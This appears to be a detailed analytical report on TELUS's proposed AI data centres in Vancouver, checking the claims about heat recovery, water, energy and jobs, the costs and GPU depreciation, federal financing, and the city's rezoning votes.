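The City of Vancouver's *2026 False Creek Neighbourhood Energy Utility Customer Rates* (2025) forecasts that the network will eventually serve three times its present floor area. At today's consumption per square metre, it would then need about 190,000 MWh a year, still less than M3 could supply. Newer buildings need less heat, so actual demand may be lower. Westbank's rezoning application also allows for a load of up to 40 MW, which would make the surplus larger.

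M3's heat matches the network's needs better in winter. The utility has 9.8 MW of sewage heat capacity and 28 MW of gas boilers, which provide backup and extra heat on the coldest days. M3 could replace most of the boilers' output during a cold spell, when the network needs the most heat and burns the most gas. At the utility's standard emissions rate of 70 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh, the whole network emits about 4,400 tonnes a year, so M3 could save at most roughly 4,000 tonnes a year at the network's present size.

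The utility gives customers who return heat a credit of half its energy charge, or about $33 per MWh. If M3 got the same credit for returning 22,000 MWh of heat, it would earn a little over $700,000 a year. Its electricity would cost about $16 million at an illustrative 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the owner would have little financial reason to maximize heat recovery.

City staff wanted to make heat delivery compulsory. Their report on M3, the City of Vancouver's *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026), called it a "material condition" and recommended that the city not enact the rezoning unless a study showed a workable way to do it. The owner would have to pay for the recovery equipment, without passing the cost on to the utility's customers, and maintain the arrangement for as long as the building stored data. The cooling system would have to make heat available to the network before releasing it outside.

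Staff did not set a minimum amount of heat that M3 must deliver. A software engineer who wrote in support of the project asked for annual figures on the heat delivered, in a letter in the City of Vancouver's *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026) hearing file. Annual reporting would be sensible because M3 could meet the staff's conditions and still release most of its heat from the roof.

### 150 West Georgia and the downtown steam system

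Creative Energy, a private utility, heats more than 200 downtown buildings from the plant beneath the proposed data centre. Its pipes carry steam, which BC Hydro says is made by burning natural gas. Steam networks usually run under pressure at about 150 to 200°C, so the data centre's coolant would be at least 100 degrees too cold to supply one.

If the plant starts with tap water at 10°C, coolant at 50°C can warm it by at most 40 degrees, which provides only about 6 per cent of the energy needed to turn it into pressurized steam. Most of the energy goes into boiling the water, which requires a higher temperature than the coolant can provide.

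A heat pump can raise server heat to the temperature needed for steam, but it would probably deliver only about two units of heat for each unit of electricity, and few commercial models can reach that temperature. Turning 100 MW of server heat into steam would take roughly another 100 MW of electricity, about half what electric boilers would use to make the same steam.

In *Creative Energy will transform Vancouver’s energy landscape for decades to come*, an opinion piece in Daily Hive, the company wrote that converting its 15 kilometres of steam pipes to hot water would "unlock" waste-heat recovery. Each customer's building would also need suitable equipment. Until the conversion, the data centre could contribute some preheating, and perhaps supply a separate hot-water branch to new buildings nearby.

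The climate benefit also depends on what the heat replaces. Creative Energy (2020) proposed electric boilers for the site that would avoid 50,000 tonnes of emissions a year. In May, Daily Hive reported that the company would start installing the new plant's equipment in late 2026 and was still a few years from finishing. Once the electric boilers are running, some of the server heat would save electricity instead of gas, which is useful in a province short of power but cuts emissions much less.

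### Would the sites heat 150,000 homes?

If TELUS recovered all 150 MW year-round and divided it among 150,000 homes, each would get an average of 1 kilowatt, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year. An average 75-square-metre suite on the city's network uses 8,200 kilowatt-hours a year. These amounts are so close that TELUS probably based its figure of 150,000 homes on the full 150 MW, which would include heat from Kamloops, 350 kilometres from the homes.

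The two Vancouver sites would have 126 MW at full size. But Daily Hive's *10-storey, artificial intelligence-focused data centre pivot for Westbank's stalled downtown Vancouver office* reports that BC Hydro had committed only 39 MW to 150 West Georgia. Adding M3's 26 MW brings the total for the two sites to 65 MW.

The table converts each amount of heat into a number of suites, each using 8,200 kilowatt-hours a year. The data centre figures assume that the sites run at full power all year and that none of the heat is wasted.

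| | Heat per year (MWh) | Equivalent homes |
|---|---|---|
| All three sites, 150 MW | 1,314,000 | 160,000 |
| The two Vancouver sites at full size, 126 MW | 1,104,000 | 135,000 |
| The two Vancouver sites on 65 MW | 569,000 | 69,000 |
| Total present demand on both heat networks (estimate) | 500,000 | 61,000 |
| M3 replacing all non-sewage heat on the city network | 22,000 | 2,700 |

The demand estimate of about 440,000 MWh a year assumes that the 50 million square feet Creative Energy serves use as much energy per square metre as the area served by the city network. Creative Energy's projection of avoided emissions implies nearly the same demand, if its boilers emit as much per MWh as other gas-fired networks in the region.

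At full size, the Vancouver sites could in theory supply heat for more than TELUS's figure of 150,000 homes, because heat pumps add the energy of their own electricity to the heat they deliver. But the two networks together use only enough heat for about 61,000 homes, and much of that goes to offices, a stadium and a hospital. Even if the data centres replaced every other source, including the sewage heat that the city has just paid to expand, they would reach about 40 per cent of TELUS's figure.

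Heat demand also peaks in winter, which an annual average does not show. The city network has about 38 MW of heating capacity for the equivalent of 7,700 suites, or nearly 5 kW each. At that ratio, 150,000 homes would need about 740 MW, although some of the network's capacity is spare. The homes would need boilers on cold mornings, and in July they would need little heat except for hot water.

In its release, TELUS promised heat for "the equivalent of 150,000 homes", which is defensible as a rough measure of energy, except that it includes Kamloops. But Entwistle said in the same release that the facilities "will heat more than 150,000 homes in metro Vancouver", which would require a heating network that nobody had announced.

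#### Results from working systems

Data centres already supply heat networks in Finland and Sweden. In Mäntsälä, a town in southern Finland, heat pumps have fed a data centre's heat into the local network since 2015. Nebius, which owns the data centre, reports recovering about 20,000 MWh a year, enough for around 2,500 homes. M3 could serve a similar number, 2,700, by replacing heat that the city network gets from other sources. In Stockholm, where the heat network is far larger than Vancouver's, around 20 data centres supply roughly 100,000 MWh a year, which would be enough for about 12,000 Vancouver suites.

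Resource Works' *Data centres for district energy* (2026) mentions two data centres on Toronto's Deep Lake Water Cooling system. That system mainly uses lake water to cool buildings, so it is weaker evidence that servers can heat homes. The Transition Accelerator's *Thermal Energy Networks in Canada Case Studies* (2025) includes data-centre heat recovery and may offer a better Canadian precedent.

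### Cooling energy

TELUS promised to use 80 per cent less energy for cooling than "traditional data centres", but did not define that term. Corporate Knights gives an estimate that cooling takes 38 to 40 per cent of the energy data centres use. At the upper figure, a data centre using 100 units of electricity would use 40 for cooling. An 80 per cent cut would reduce cooling to 8 units and the total to 68.

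TELUS's figure of an 80 per cent cut in cooling energy is plausible if liquid cooling is compared with an old, air-cooled data centre. But Google reports that cooling and all other overheads add only about 9 per cent to the electricity its computers use, and cutting cooling by 80 per cent from that level would be extremely difficult. The figure is therefore not evidence that TELUS's sites would use much less energy than other new data centres.

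The heat pumps might use 6 or 7 MW to raise all of M3's heat to the city network's temperature. If TELUS counted this electricity as heating and left it out of the cooling figure, the saving would look larger than the drop in the site's total consumption.

### Water

TELUS told The Tyee that the data centres would save an estimated 300 million litres of water a year at full scale. If that is a 90 per cent reduction, the baseline is about 333 million litres and the sites would still use about 33 million, about as much as 400 people use at home.

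The baseline for the two Vancouver sites works out to 0.3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. Recent estimates of the American average are slightly higher, and older ones are several times higher, so TELUS does not seem to have inflated its savings by choosing an especially wasteful baseline.

"Closed-loop" describes the coolant, which circulates without evaporating. The site must still release the heat, either by evaporating water in a cooling tower or by blowing air over dry radiators. At 126 MW, evaporation would use about 4.5 million litres a day, so a year's allowance of 33 million litres would last about a week. To keep its promise, TELUS would have had to release nearly all of the unused heat with dry radiators, which need more fans and electricity.

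City staff answered residents' concerns about water by pointing to the building bylaw, which requires data centres to recirculate cooling water. The software engineer wanted a firm estimate of annual water use, and metering after the building opened. Recirculation alone doesn't prevent high consumption, because cooling towers lose some of the water they recirculate to evaporation.

TELUS also planned to use recycled water from BC Place but gave no quantity. ovr.news' *Vancouver AI Centres Will Capture Waste Heat* (2026), an automated summary of a Vancouver Sun article, describes the source as rainwater and the share as unknown. Creative Energy's 2020 plan for the electric steam plant already included harvesting over 7 million litres of rainwater a year, which would cover about a fifth of the data centres' needs if the steam plant didn't use it. The stadium's roughly four-hectare roof catches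 more than 33 million litres of rain in a typical year, but most of it falls in winter, and a data centre needs most of its cooling water in summer.

### The 98 per cent renewable claim

TELUS's figure of 98 per cent renewable power appears to be the share for BC Hydro's own generation. If so, the advantage comes from locating in British Columbia, and any other BC Hydro customer could make the same claim. The city's rates report uses an emissions factor of 9.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per MWh for BC Hydro. At that rate, the full 150 MW plan would emit about 13,000 tonnes a year, compared with several hundred thousand tonnes for a gas-fired supply.

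Environmental Defence and the BC Greens questioned the 98 per cent figure because the province imports electricity, according to ovr.news. Their objection is reasonable, particularly for new demand. The figure is an average for the power BC Hydro already supplies, but if the utility has to import more in a dry year to serve a new data centre, some of the extra electricity may come from gas plants elsewhere. Entwistle's statement that heat recovery would eliminate "the overall carbon footprint" goes further than the evidence allows.

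### Noise, summer heat and backup generators

In a letter in the City of Vancouver's *CD-1 Rezoning* (2026) file of opposing comments, a person who works next door to M3 objected to noise, water use and pollution. TELUS told The Tyee that soundproofing and acoustic engineering would prevent noise pollution "to the greatest extent possible", but gave no decibel limit. City staff responded to similar comments by saying that the noise bylaw covers industrial sites.

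Liquid cooling removes many of the small fans inside the servers, but the rooftop coolers have large ones. They would work hardest on hot nights, when the heat network takes the least heat and residents have their windows open. The software engineer asked for noise modelling with all the equipment running at night, and for tests after M3 opened. Without a published noise study, outsiders can't judge whether TELUS's soundproofing would have been enough.

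Torin LaRocque, who organized a march against the data centres in May, told The Tyee that they would make Vancouver hotter. At full power, M3 would produce 26 MW of heat. The city's heating network uses about 7 MW on average and less in summer, so M3 would release at least 19 MW into the air on a hot day. The full 26 MW is equivalent to the midday sunlight on nearly three hectares, about ten times the area of M3's lot. This heat could noticeably warm the air near the roof, but would have little effect on the temperature of the whole city.

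Westbank did not answer The Tyee's questions. It told Daily Hive that M3 already hosts a data centre and that the urban sites can connect to district energy, "which is what allows the projects to achieve low carbon outcomes". This is a reasonable reply about winter emissions, but it doesn't address heat in summer, when the connection helps least. An existing data centre inside an office building is also a poor guide to the effects of a 26 MW one.

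The developers do not appear to have published the number of backup generators, their fuel or their testing schedule, which the software engineer wanted disclosed. Data centres usually have diesel generators and run them regularly to test them. Backing up all of M3 would take about a dozen large ones. TELUS might have needed fewer because it could pause training jobs during a power failure, but customers running an AI service for a hospital or bank would expect it to stay on.

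## Costs, revenue and federal financial support

TELUS has not published a price for the plan it announced in May. The best starting point for an estimate is a rule of thumb from Brookfield, a large data centre investor. Torys cited it in January to show applicants how much capital they would need. Brookfield's *Infrastructure outlook* (2025) puts the cost of building a very large data centre at over $10 million per megawatt, and adds that the computing equipment inside "can exceed" $30 million per megawatt. At those rates, 150 MW would cost $1.5 billion for the buildings and $4.5 billion for the equipment, a total of $6 billion.

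Neither Torys nor Brookfield specifies the currency. It is probably US dollars, since Brookfield's *2026 Investment Outlook*, which repeats the estimate, gives New York as the company's headquarters and uses the same plain dollar sign for American markets. At an assumed rate of 1.40 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, US$6 billion is about C$8.4 billion. Bell expects 1,200 MW in Saskatchewan to cost $50 billion, or about $42 million per megawatt. At that cost per megawatt, the TELUS plan would cost about C$6.3 billion.

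The table applies Brookfield's rates to each site.

| | Building (US$ billion) | Computing equipment (US$ billion) | Total (US$ billion) | Total (C$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamloops, now planned at 20 MW | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| M3, 26 MW | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 150 West Georgia, 100 MW | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| The full May plan, 150 MW | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

These estimates are rough. Kamloops should cost less than the table shows because TELUS already has a building there, while a ten-storey data centre above a working steam plant would probably cost more. Brookfield doesn't specify whether a megawatt means power for the computers alone or the whole site. TELUS's 150 MW includes cooling, so the estimate is somewhat too high if Brookfield meant only the computers.

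The equipment budget, which includes servers, networking and storage, averages US$75,000 per GPU for 60,000 GPUs. The number of GPUs is uncertain, because the planned numbers BetaKit gave for the three sites add up to about 75,500. That would lower the average to about US$60,000.

Unlike a building, the equipment can't last for decades. If TELUS replaced the GPUs every five years at the same price, it would spend US$18 billion on equipment over 20 years, 12 times the cost of the buildings.

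### How chip ageing affects the return

GPUs can run for many years, but they lose value much sooner because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Customers then pay less to use the old ones. An owner who borrows to buy GPUs therefore takes a risk on how long customers will pay a good price to use them.

The following example is for one GPU, in US dollars. The purchase price comes from Brookfield's estimate, and the other numbers are invented:

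- Purchase price: $75,000, with no resale value at the end.
- Rental price: $5 per hour.
- Share of hours sold: 80 per cent, or 7,008 hours a year.
- Running costs: $10,000 a year for power, staff, software and a share of the building.

The GPU brings in about $35,000 a year, or $25,000 after running costs. Three years of this net income only covers the purchase price, so an owner who borrowed the money would have a loss equal to the interest. Net income reaches twice the purchase price after six years. The table also shows two less favourable six-year cases.

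| Years in use | Rental price | Hours sold | Profit over the GPU's life | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $5 | 80% | About zero | 0% |
| 6 | $5 | 80% | $75,000 | 24% |
| 6 | $5, falling to $2.50 after three years | 80% | $23,000 | 11% |
| 6 | $5 | 50% | Loss of $4,000 | Below zero |

The third row is probably the most realistic of the six-year cases, because an old GPU rarely rents for as much as a new one. An 11 per cent return may be acceptable to a company with steady customers, but it leaves little room for a late opening or a slow first year.

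Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. The current shortage of computing capacity supports using such a long period, because customers will rent even old chips when capacity is scarce. In November, Josh Scott of BetaKit quoted Ali Asaria of the Canadian AI startup Transformer Lab as saying that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price". But the shortage could end well before a GPU bought today is six years old.

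British Columbia's power limits give TELUS a reason to replace GPUs earlier. The Kamloops data centre is planned at 20 MW, and TELUS can't easily get more power there. If a new GPU does twice as much work per watt, TELUS could earn more by using the old GPUs' power to run new ones. An operator with spare electricity could keep both running, but TELUS might have to remove the old GPUs while they were still profitable.

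Long contracts protect the owner from some of this risk. If a customer signs for three years at $5 an hour, the price can't fall during that time, and the owner in the example recovers the purchase price before needing another customer. TELUS has not disclosed how long its Rimouski contracts last.

### The $9 billion and the jobs

TELUS published no method for its claim of $9 billion in economic value, so the number could be total spending on construction and equipment. It could also be the project's contribution to gross domestic product (GDP), which excludes the value of imports, or a wider total that includes suppliers' sales and workers' spending.

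Total spending seems the most likely main component of the $9 billion figure, because C$8.4 billion is close to that amount. Similarly, the Government of Saskatchewan expected Bell's original data centre there, planned at 300 MW, to generate "up to $12 billion in economic value". That is $40 million per megawatt, nearly the same as the cost per megawatt of Bell's larger plan.

If the $9 billion figure is mostly spending, it greatly overstates the benefit to British Columbia. About three-quarters of the money would go on computing equipment, and most of that would pay for imports from Nvidia and other foreign suppliers. At Brookfield's rates, the buildings would cost only about C$2.1 billion. Canadian companies would also earn money from operating the sites, but much of the early revenue would go towards the GPUs.

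Wages can't account for much of the $9 billion either. If all 1,000 construction workers earned $100,000 a year for six years, and 525 permanent employees earned $120,000 a year for ten, their combined pay would be about $1.2 billion, less than a seventh of the total.

The figure of 525 permanent jobs comes from BetaKit, while TELUS promised only "hundreds" in its release. Either figure is high for a data centre business. The 525 jobs equal 3.5 per megawatt, while Saskatchewan expected at least 80 operating jobs at Bell's site, or about 0.3 per megawatt. TELUS had some reason to expect a larger staff, since it planned three sites and runs its own cloud service, which needs engineers and salespeople. But those employees could work anywhere, and some may already work for TELUS. TELUS's total may also include indirect jobs, because its release did not separate them from operating jobs, as Saskatchewan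 did with an estimated 750 "spin-off" jobs.

The construction figure is easier to believe, because 1,000 workers is plausible for three large sites. But TELUS did not specify how long the jobs would last, and 1,000 people working for one year is a much smaller benefit than 1,000 working until 2032.

Even if all 525 permanent jobs were new, the plan would require more than US$11 million of investment for each one. That makes jobs a weak argument for subsidizing the plan, though not a reason to reject private investment in it. The claimed figures covered all three sites together. Kamloops, at 20 MW, accounts for about 13 per cent of the planned capacity, and its proportional share would be 70 jobs.

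Nine days after the announcement, TELUS (2026) promised to invest more than $15 billion in British Columbia over five years. This figure covers "network infrastructure and operations" across the province, so it is not the cost of the data centres. It averages $3 billion a year, which is more than TELUS's capital spending in all of Canada. Much of it must therefore be ordinary operating costs.

### TELUS's finances under Victor Dodig

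TELUS had a lot of debt and falling earnings when Dodig took over. TELUS (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that net debt at the end of June 2026 was 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA, a measure of yearly earnings before interest, taxes and the declining value of equipment. If yearly earnings are estimated at four times that quarter's, net debt was roughly $25 billion.

TELUS wants to reduce the ratio to 3.0 or lower by the end of 2028, a year later than it had planned. It blamed the delay on price competition and on fewer new subscribers as population growth slowed. On 31 July it cut its yearly dividend by 55 per cent, from about $1.67 a share to $0.75, which should save $2.7 billion by the end of 2028, all of it for reducing debt. Maher Yaghi, an analyst at Scotiabank, called the cut "necessary to restore financial flexibility", according to CTV News. Hathout reported in *Telus cuts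 dividend, pauses acquisitions in refocus* that TELUS had also stopped buying other companies for now.

The AI factories did not cause these problems. Morningstar's *Telus Earnings* called the telecom business's second quarter decent and blamed the poor results on TELUS Health and TELUS Digital. TELUS cut the book value of TELUS Digital by $2.1 billion that quarter. It took an $800 million charge on TELUS Health in the third quarter and had a net loss of $660 million, according to Telecompaper's *Telus reports Q3 net loss of CAD 660 mln*. Neither charge used cash, but both mean TELUS now expects less from the businesses it had hoped would grow.

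On 6 November, Dodig announced a plan to cut yearly costs by $900 million by the end of 2028 and to "double down" on telecommunications. BNN Bloomberg's *Telus targets $900M in annual cost savings* (2026) reported that TELUS Health and the agriculture and consumer goods business were the first candidates for sale. Dodig said they were "probably best in the hands of other capital providers over time".

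TELUS expects to spend about C$2.6 billion on all its capital projects in 2026 and wants to reduce capital spending to 10 per cent of revenue, or about C$2 billion a year. Owning 60,000 GPUs would have made that difficult. At Brookfield's rate, buying all the computing equipment itself would have cost TELUS about C$6.3 billion by 2032, or roughly C$1 billion a year, which is half of the target.

Borrowing C$6.3 billion would raise TELUS's debt ratio from 3.5 to about 4.4 before the GPUs earned anything. If all 60,000 then earned as much as the GPU in the example, yearly EBITDA would rise by about C$2.1 billion and the ratio would fall to 3.4. But EBITDA leaves out the cost of replacing the GPUs. If they lasted only three years, TELUS would need all of the extra C$2.1 billion each year to buy new ones, leaving none to repay the debt.

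#### Selling space instead of computing time

TELUS could avoid most of the cost of a fully equipped data centre by building only the shell and connecting it to its fibre network. Tenants would bring their own GPUs and pay rent for the space, power and connection. At Brookfield's rates, a 20 MW shell costs about US$200 million, compared with US$800 million for a fully equipped site.

Bell already does this, with tenants such as CoreWeave and Cerebras. Brookfield also tries to stay out of its customers' choice of chips. Udhay Mathialagan, who runs its data centre business, said Brookfield does not pay for building alterations when a customer's needs change, according to MarketBeat. A landlord still risks a tenant going bankrupt or leaving when the lease ends. Ageing GPUs are mainly the tenant's problem, but they become the landlord's too if the tenant can no longer pay the rent.

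TELUS does not appear to have announced that it will stop buying GPUs, and in July it still listed "digital and AI infrastructure" among its investment priorities. However, its promise to put money where "returns exceed the cost of capital" is a small sign of more caution, because a three-year GPU in the example would fail that test.

TELUS also added $300 million to its $2.3 billion capital budget for 2026, partly for AI data centres. It said the data centre spending included "network infrastructure upgrades and site enablement", which suggests preparing buildings more than buying GPUs. The entire $300 million would buy enough computing equipment for only about 7 MW.

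Renting out shells could weaken TELUS's claim to sovereignty. If an American company rented the Kamloops site and ran its own GPUs there, a Canadian company would own the building, but the American company would control the computers and the data on them. TELUS could prevent this by accepting only Canadian tenants, though it would then have fewer to choose from.

#### Westbank and Allied Properties

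Westbank is a private company and doesn't have to publish accounts, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it could invest in the Vancouver sites. At Brookfield's rate, the two buildings would cost about C$1.8 billion without computing equipment. Scott explained that developers usually need large commitments from customers before lenders will finance a data centre. TELUS was an obvious source of such a commitment, and when it left, Westbank needed another company to lease the space or buy about US$3.8 billion of equipment.

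Allied Properties, a real estate investment trust that has lent money to Westbank, may also have an interest in what happens to the sites, though it is unclear how much of its money depends on them. A data centre could let both companies earn income from 150 West Georgia, where Westbank's planned office tower had stalled. But construction would still need financing, and a lender would want to see a signed lease from the new partner.

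### Federal support

Ottawa has changed its approach to financing data centres several times. In December 2024, Justin Trudeau's government offered $15 billion in debt and equity financing for data centres with Canadian pension funds as investors, hoping to generate $45 billion of projects. That program never launched, according to The Logic. Mark Carney's first budget, in November 2025, did not revive it and gave Solomon no new capital for negotiating with developers. A senior official suggested at the time that the government might support projects by guaranteeing revenue or agreeing to buy compute for its own use.

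TELUS therefore announced its plan while Ottawa had little money set aside for it.

#### The Cohere award

Ottawa supported Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models, in a different way, awarding it $240 million to buy processing power from a new CoreWeave data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. Hemmadi cited the deal as an example of spending under the Strategic Response Fund, which also has money for AI infrastructure.

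At the example's price of US$5 per GPU-hour, $240 million would pay for a year's use of about 3,900 GPUs, nearly eight times as many as TELUS first installed in Rimouski. The money helps Cohere directly and helps CoreWeave by giving it a customer with federal money to spend.

The award is an awkward precedent for sovereign compute. The customer is Canadian and the data centre is in Canada, but CoreWeave is an American company subject to the CLOUD Act. Ottawa used the money to support a Canadian AI developer, but a similar award to a TELUS customer could have helped build up a Canadian cloud provider as well.

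#### Budget 2026

The government set a new target in Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 MW of sovereign compute "through new financial tools, such as backstops and offtake agreements". The aim is "to mobilize private capital and expand compute capacity" (quoted in Scott).

It is unclear how much money the government has set aside for this, and Scott reported that details still appeared to be under development. Building and equipping 500 MW would cost about C$21 billion at Bell's cost per megawatt and C$28 billion at Brookfield's. Ottawa hopes private investors will pay most of this. According to a Boston Consulting Group report cited by Scott, Canada now has about 300 MW of AI data centre capacity, so the target is large by Canadian standards, though it could be spread over several projects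 and years.

Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the $2 billion compute strategy, described the plan as a response to a "chicken-and-egg" problem. A developer needs customers with good credit to get a loan, but a young AI company needs compute before it can become one. Given the choice, the developer will sell to an established foreign company. Ottawa seems to want to group smaller companies together and guarantee payment for the compute they have agreed to buy.

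The budget came out nine days before news broke that TELUS had left the Vancouver projects. TELUS may already have decided to leave by then, but if it had not, the promise of these tools was not enough to keep it in the projects.

#### Who bears the loss

An offtake agreement commits the buyer to purchase capacity in advance. A backstop commits the government to pay only if something goes wrong, such as sales falling or a borrower failing to repay a loan. An award to a customer, such as the one to Cohere, pays for compute that the customer chooses to buy.

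Suppose a data centre costs its owner $100 million a year, including loan payments, and would bring in $120 million if it sold all its capacity. In a weak year it sells only 60 per cent, for $72 million. Ottawa could have offered one of three kinds of support:

- An award of $30 million to a startup, which spends it on 25 per cent of the capacity.
- An offtake agreement to buy 30 per cent of the capacity for $36 million.
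- A backstop that brings the owner's revenue up to $90 million if sales fall below that amount.

The table compares the weak year with a strong one in which the owner sells everything. All amounts are invented and in millions of dollars.

| | Ottawa pays, weak year | Owner's profit, weak year | Ottawa pays, strong year | Owner's profit, strong year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0 | −28 | 0 | 20 |
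| Award to a customer | 30 | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Offtake agreement | 36 | 8 | 36 | 20 |
| Backstop | 18 | −10 | 0 | 20 |

Without federal support, the owner bears the loss, though the lenders may share it if the owner runs out of money. Under the backstop, Ottawa and the owner split the loss, and Ottawa pays nothing in a strong year. But Ottawa gets no compute for its $18 million unless it negotiates for some.

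The offtake agreement costs the most, but it gives Ottawa 30 per cent of the capacity to use or resell. If federal departments needed only two-thirds of that compute and nobody bought the rest, Ottawa would waste $12 million of the $36 million. The award also has a fixed cost, but the startup gets the compute.

Under the kind of guarantee Mullin described, Ottawa's loss would also depend on how quickly the GPUs aged. Suppose a startup agrees to buy $12 million of compute a year for five years, then goes bankrupt after two, still owing $36 million. If the shortage continues, the data centre can sell the same hours to someone else at full price, and Ottawa pays nothing. If newer GPUs have halved the rental price, the data centre gets only $18 million, and Ottawa covers the other $18 million.

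At the power use and prices in the earlier example, the full 500 MW would run 200,000 GPUs, whose compute would sell for almost C$10 billion a year. Covering a tenth of those sales would cost Ottawa about $1 billion a year, as much as the entire AI Compute Access Fund. Potter reported that the fund grew from $300 million to $1 billion in November.

#### Supporters and critics

Mullin thinks 500 MW is a reasonable target, because it would be a lot of compute today but perhaps only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. Jaxson Khan, of the consultancy Aperture AI, thinks the plan could give Canada a strong competitive advantage if the government sets the terms well. The federal government has used similar tools for carbon capture and mining projects.

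The shortage partly supports Conservative critic Ben Lobb's argument in May that data centres don't need tax dollars. If developers can already choose among buyers, a guarantee may not lead them to build more. It may only give Canadian startups access ahead of foreign companies. That could still be a sensible use of public money, but the government would have to judge the program by who gets the compute rather than by how much capacity it adds.

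Avi Lewis of the NDP objected to "massive corporate AI data centres unleashed without any democratic debate". A backstop makes the lack of debate more serious because its cost is easy to overlook. The government may pay nothing for years and then owe a large sum after the politicians who approved the backstop have left office.

The investors acknowledge that the industry could build too many data centres. Mathialagan told analysts in January that the sector "remains exposed to overbuilding, technological change and disruption", according to New Project Media's *EARNINGS*. If it did overbuild, rental prices would fall and many AI startups would probably fail at about the same time, so Ottawa would have to pay on many of its guarantees at once. Ottawa could limit the damage by capping each guarantee, spreading the guarantees over several years and making data centre owners bear the first part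 of any loss. The owners would then have a reason to check whether a startup could pay before signing the contract.

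## Vancouver's approval process and TELUS's withdrawal

The federal government could endorse the TELUS project but could not authorize its construction in Vancouver. Canada's constitution gives the provinces power over local land use, and British Columbia has passed that power to the city through the Vancouver Charter, a provincial law. ISED makes the final decision on where telecommunications companies put cellphone towers, but the large-scale initiative gave it no similar power over data centres. Both Vancouver buildings therefore needed the city's approval, and neither had it when TELUS withdrew.

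### What M3 needed

The zoning at M3 does not allow data centres. In September 2025 Westbank applied to replace it with custom zoning that would add "bulk data storage", the city's term for this use. A rezoning of this kind goes through roughly five steps:

1. The developer submits plans, and city staff review them and collect public comments.
2. Staff make a recommendation, and council decides whether to send the application to a public hearing.
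3. After the hearing, council votes on whether to approve the rezoning in principle, usually with conditions.
4. The developer meets the conditions, and council enacts the new zoning by-law.
5. The developer gets a development permit and then a building permit.

M3 reached the second step. In a report dated 30 June 2026, the City of Vancouver's planning staff recommended approval. They classed data storage as an industrial use, which fitted the official plan for the area, so council could legally have decided without a hearing. Staff recommended one anyway because the public had sent about 579 submissions.

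The staff report also shows that TELUS's opening date of late 2026 had become unrealistic. Westbank had not given staff detailed floor plans. It had asked for a floor space ratio of 3.0, meaning a total floor area three times that of the lot. Underground parking doesn't count towards that ratio, but underground space used for computers does, so staff estimated that the data centre would need a ratio of up to 4.2. If they were right, Westbank would have had to apply for a second zoning change to use the basement as planned.

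Staff also wanted the heat-recovery system working before anyone occupied the building. If council had approved M3 on 23 July, the original hearing date, Westbank would have had about five months to study heat recovery, sign the legal agreements, get permits and convert the building. Hemmadi's date of late 2027 was much more plausible.

(Staff count three storeys above ground and two below, where Daily Hive counts six storeys. They put the floor area at about 89,000 square feet above ground and 125,000 with the basement.)

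The downtown site was further behind. On 23 July, Daily Hive reported that Westbank had not yet applied to build the data centre at 150 West Georgia, and described the project as substantially more complex than M3. At 400,000 square feet, it would also be several times the size of M3. It is unclear whether replacing the approved office tower with a data centre would need new zoning or only new permits.

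### The protests and their demands

The group No AI Data Centres in Vancouver organized protest marches that drew hundreds of people, according to Daily Hive's *Vancouver councillor wants to pump the brakes on AI data centres*. The first was in May, and in late July The Tyee (2026) reported that a third rally was planned for that Sunday. BC Greens leader Emily Lowan later spoke of "thousands" in the streets, which may be a total for all the marches.

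The opponents wanted different things. Protesters called for the city to cancel the projects. COPE, a left-wing municipal party, and the BC Greens wanted a moratorium on building data centres until people understood the effects better. Lucy Maloney, a councillor from OneCity, another municipal party, wanted the city to assess each project before deciding on it.

Of the 289 people who commented on M3 through the city's online form between December 2025 and May 2026, 275 opposed the rezoning, 3 supported it and 11 had mixed views. This is not a reliable measure of opinion in Vancouver, because people who object to a project are more likely to write in. A few more supporters wrote before the planned hearing. One letter in the City of Vancouver's file argued that Canadians need to own the places where their data is stored, and another called the conversion a sensible use of protected industrial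 land.

Some objections were about water, noise and electricity, which a developer can partly address through better design. Others were harder to resolve. Many people wanted housing on the site, but staff replied that city policy does not support housing on that industrial land. Some worried about which organizations would use the computers, and staff answered that the city has no policy on businesses with contentious clients. Many people at one protest objected to AI itself (Jäger, 2026, *Telus pulls out of AI data centre projects in Vancouver*), an objection that better design would not have addressed.

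Opposition extended beyond Vancouver. In August, *Vancouver's AI Data Centre Divide Deepens* (Dellplain, 2026) cited a national poll in which most Canadians opposed government support for building data centres.

### Two July votes

On 14 July council sent the M3 application to a public hearing, to take place nine days later. The next day it debated a motion from Maloney that would have delayed the decision. In Maloney (2026), in *Addressing the Risks of Digital Infrastructure*, she asked staff to report on:

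- a requirement for developers to commission an independent assessment of a data centre's effects before rezoning or permits
- a special business licence, with yearly public figures on water, power and noise
- ways for the public to share in the profits, such as a larger payment from the developer when council rezones a site
- noise complaints at existing data centres, including a building at 175 West Cordova that was already being converted

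She wanted the reports on the first three before council scheduled any decision on M3.

The request for a larger payment had a clear basis in the M3 file, where staff expected the rezoning to bring in $0 in development charges and community contributions. The city charges developers mainly for adding floor area, and Westbank claimed to be adding none. Westbank would have owed money if it later needed the higher floor space ratio.

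All 21 members of the public who spoke on the motion supported it, according to Vancouver City Council's *Report to Council* (2026). It lost by seven votes to three, with Mayor Ken Sim and six councillors opposed. Pete Fry, who would become mayor that fall, was absent. The minutes do not record why the seven voted against it. At the same meeting, council backed a plan by Mike Klassen, a councillor from the majority ABC party, to look into building a technology hub. Only Maloney and Sean Orr of COPE opposed it.

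Maloney denied being against business or technology. She told Dellplain that a city government should be neither "unquestioning cheerleaders for AI" nor "immovable naysayers".

#### The reversal

Six days after defeating Maloney's motion, council delayed the M3 decision anyway. Lisa Dominato, an ABC councillor who had voted against the motion, proposed moving the hearing to a later date. Council decided it should first cancel its earlier decision to hold the hearing, and did so unanimously on 21 July, with Mayor Sim absent.

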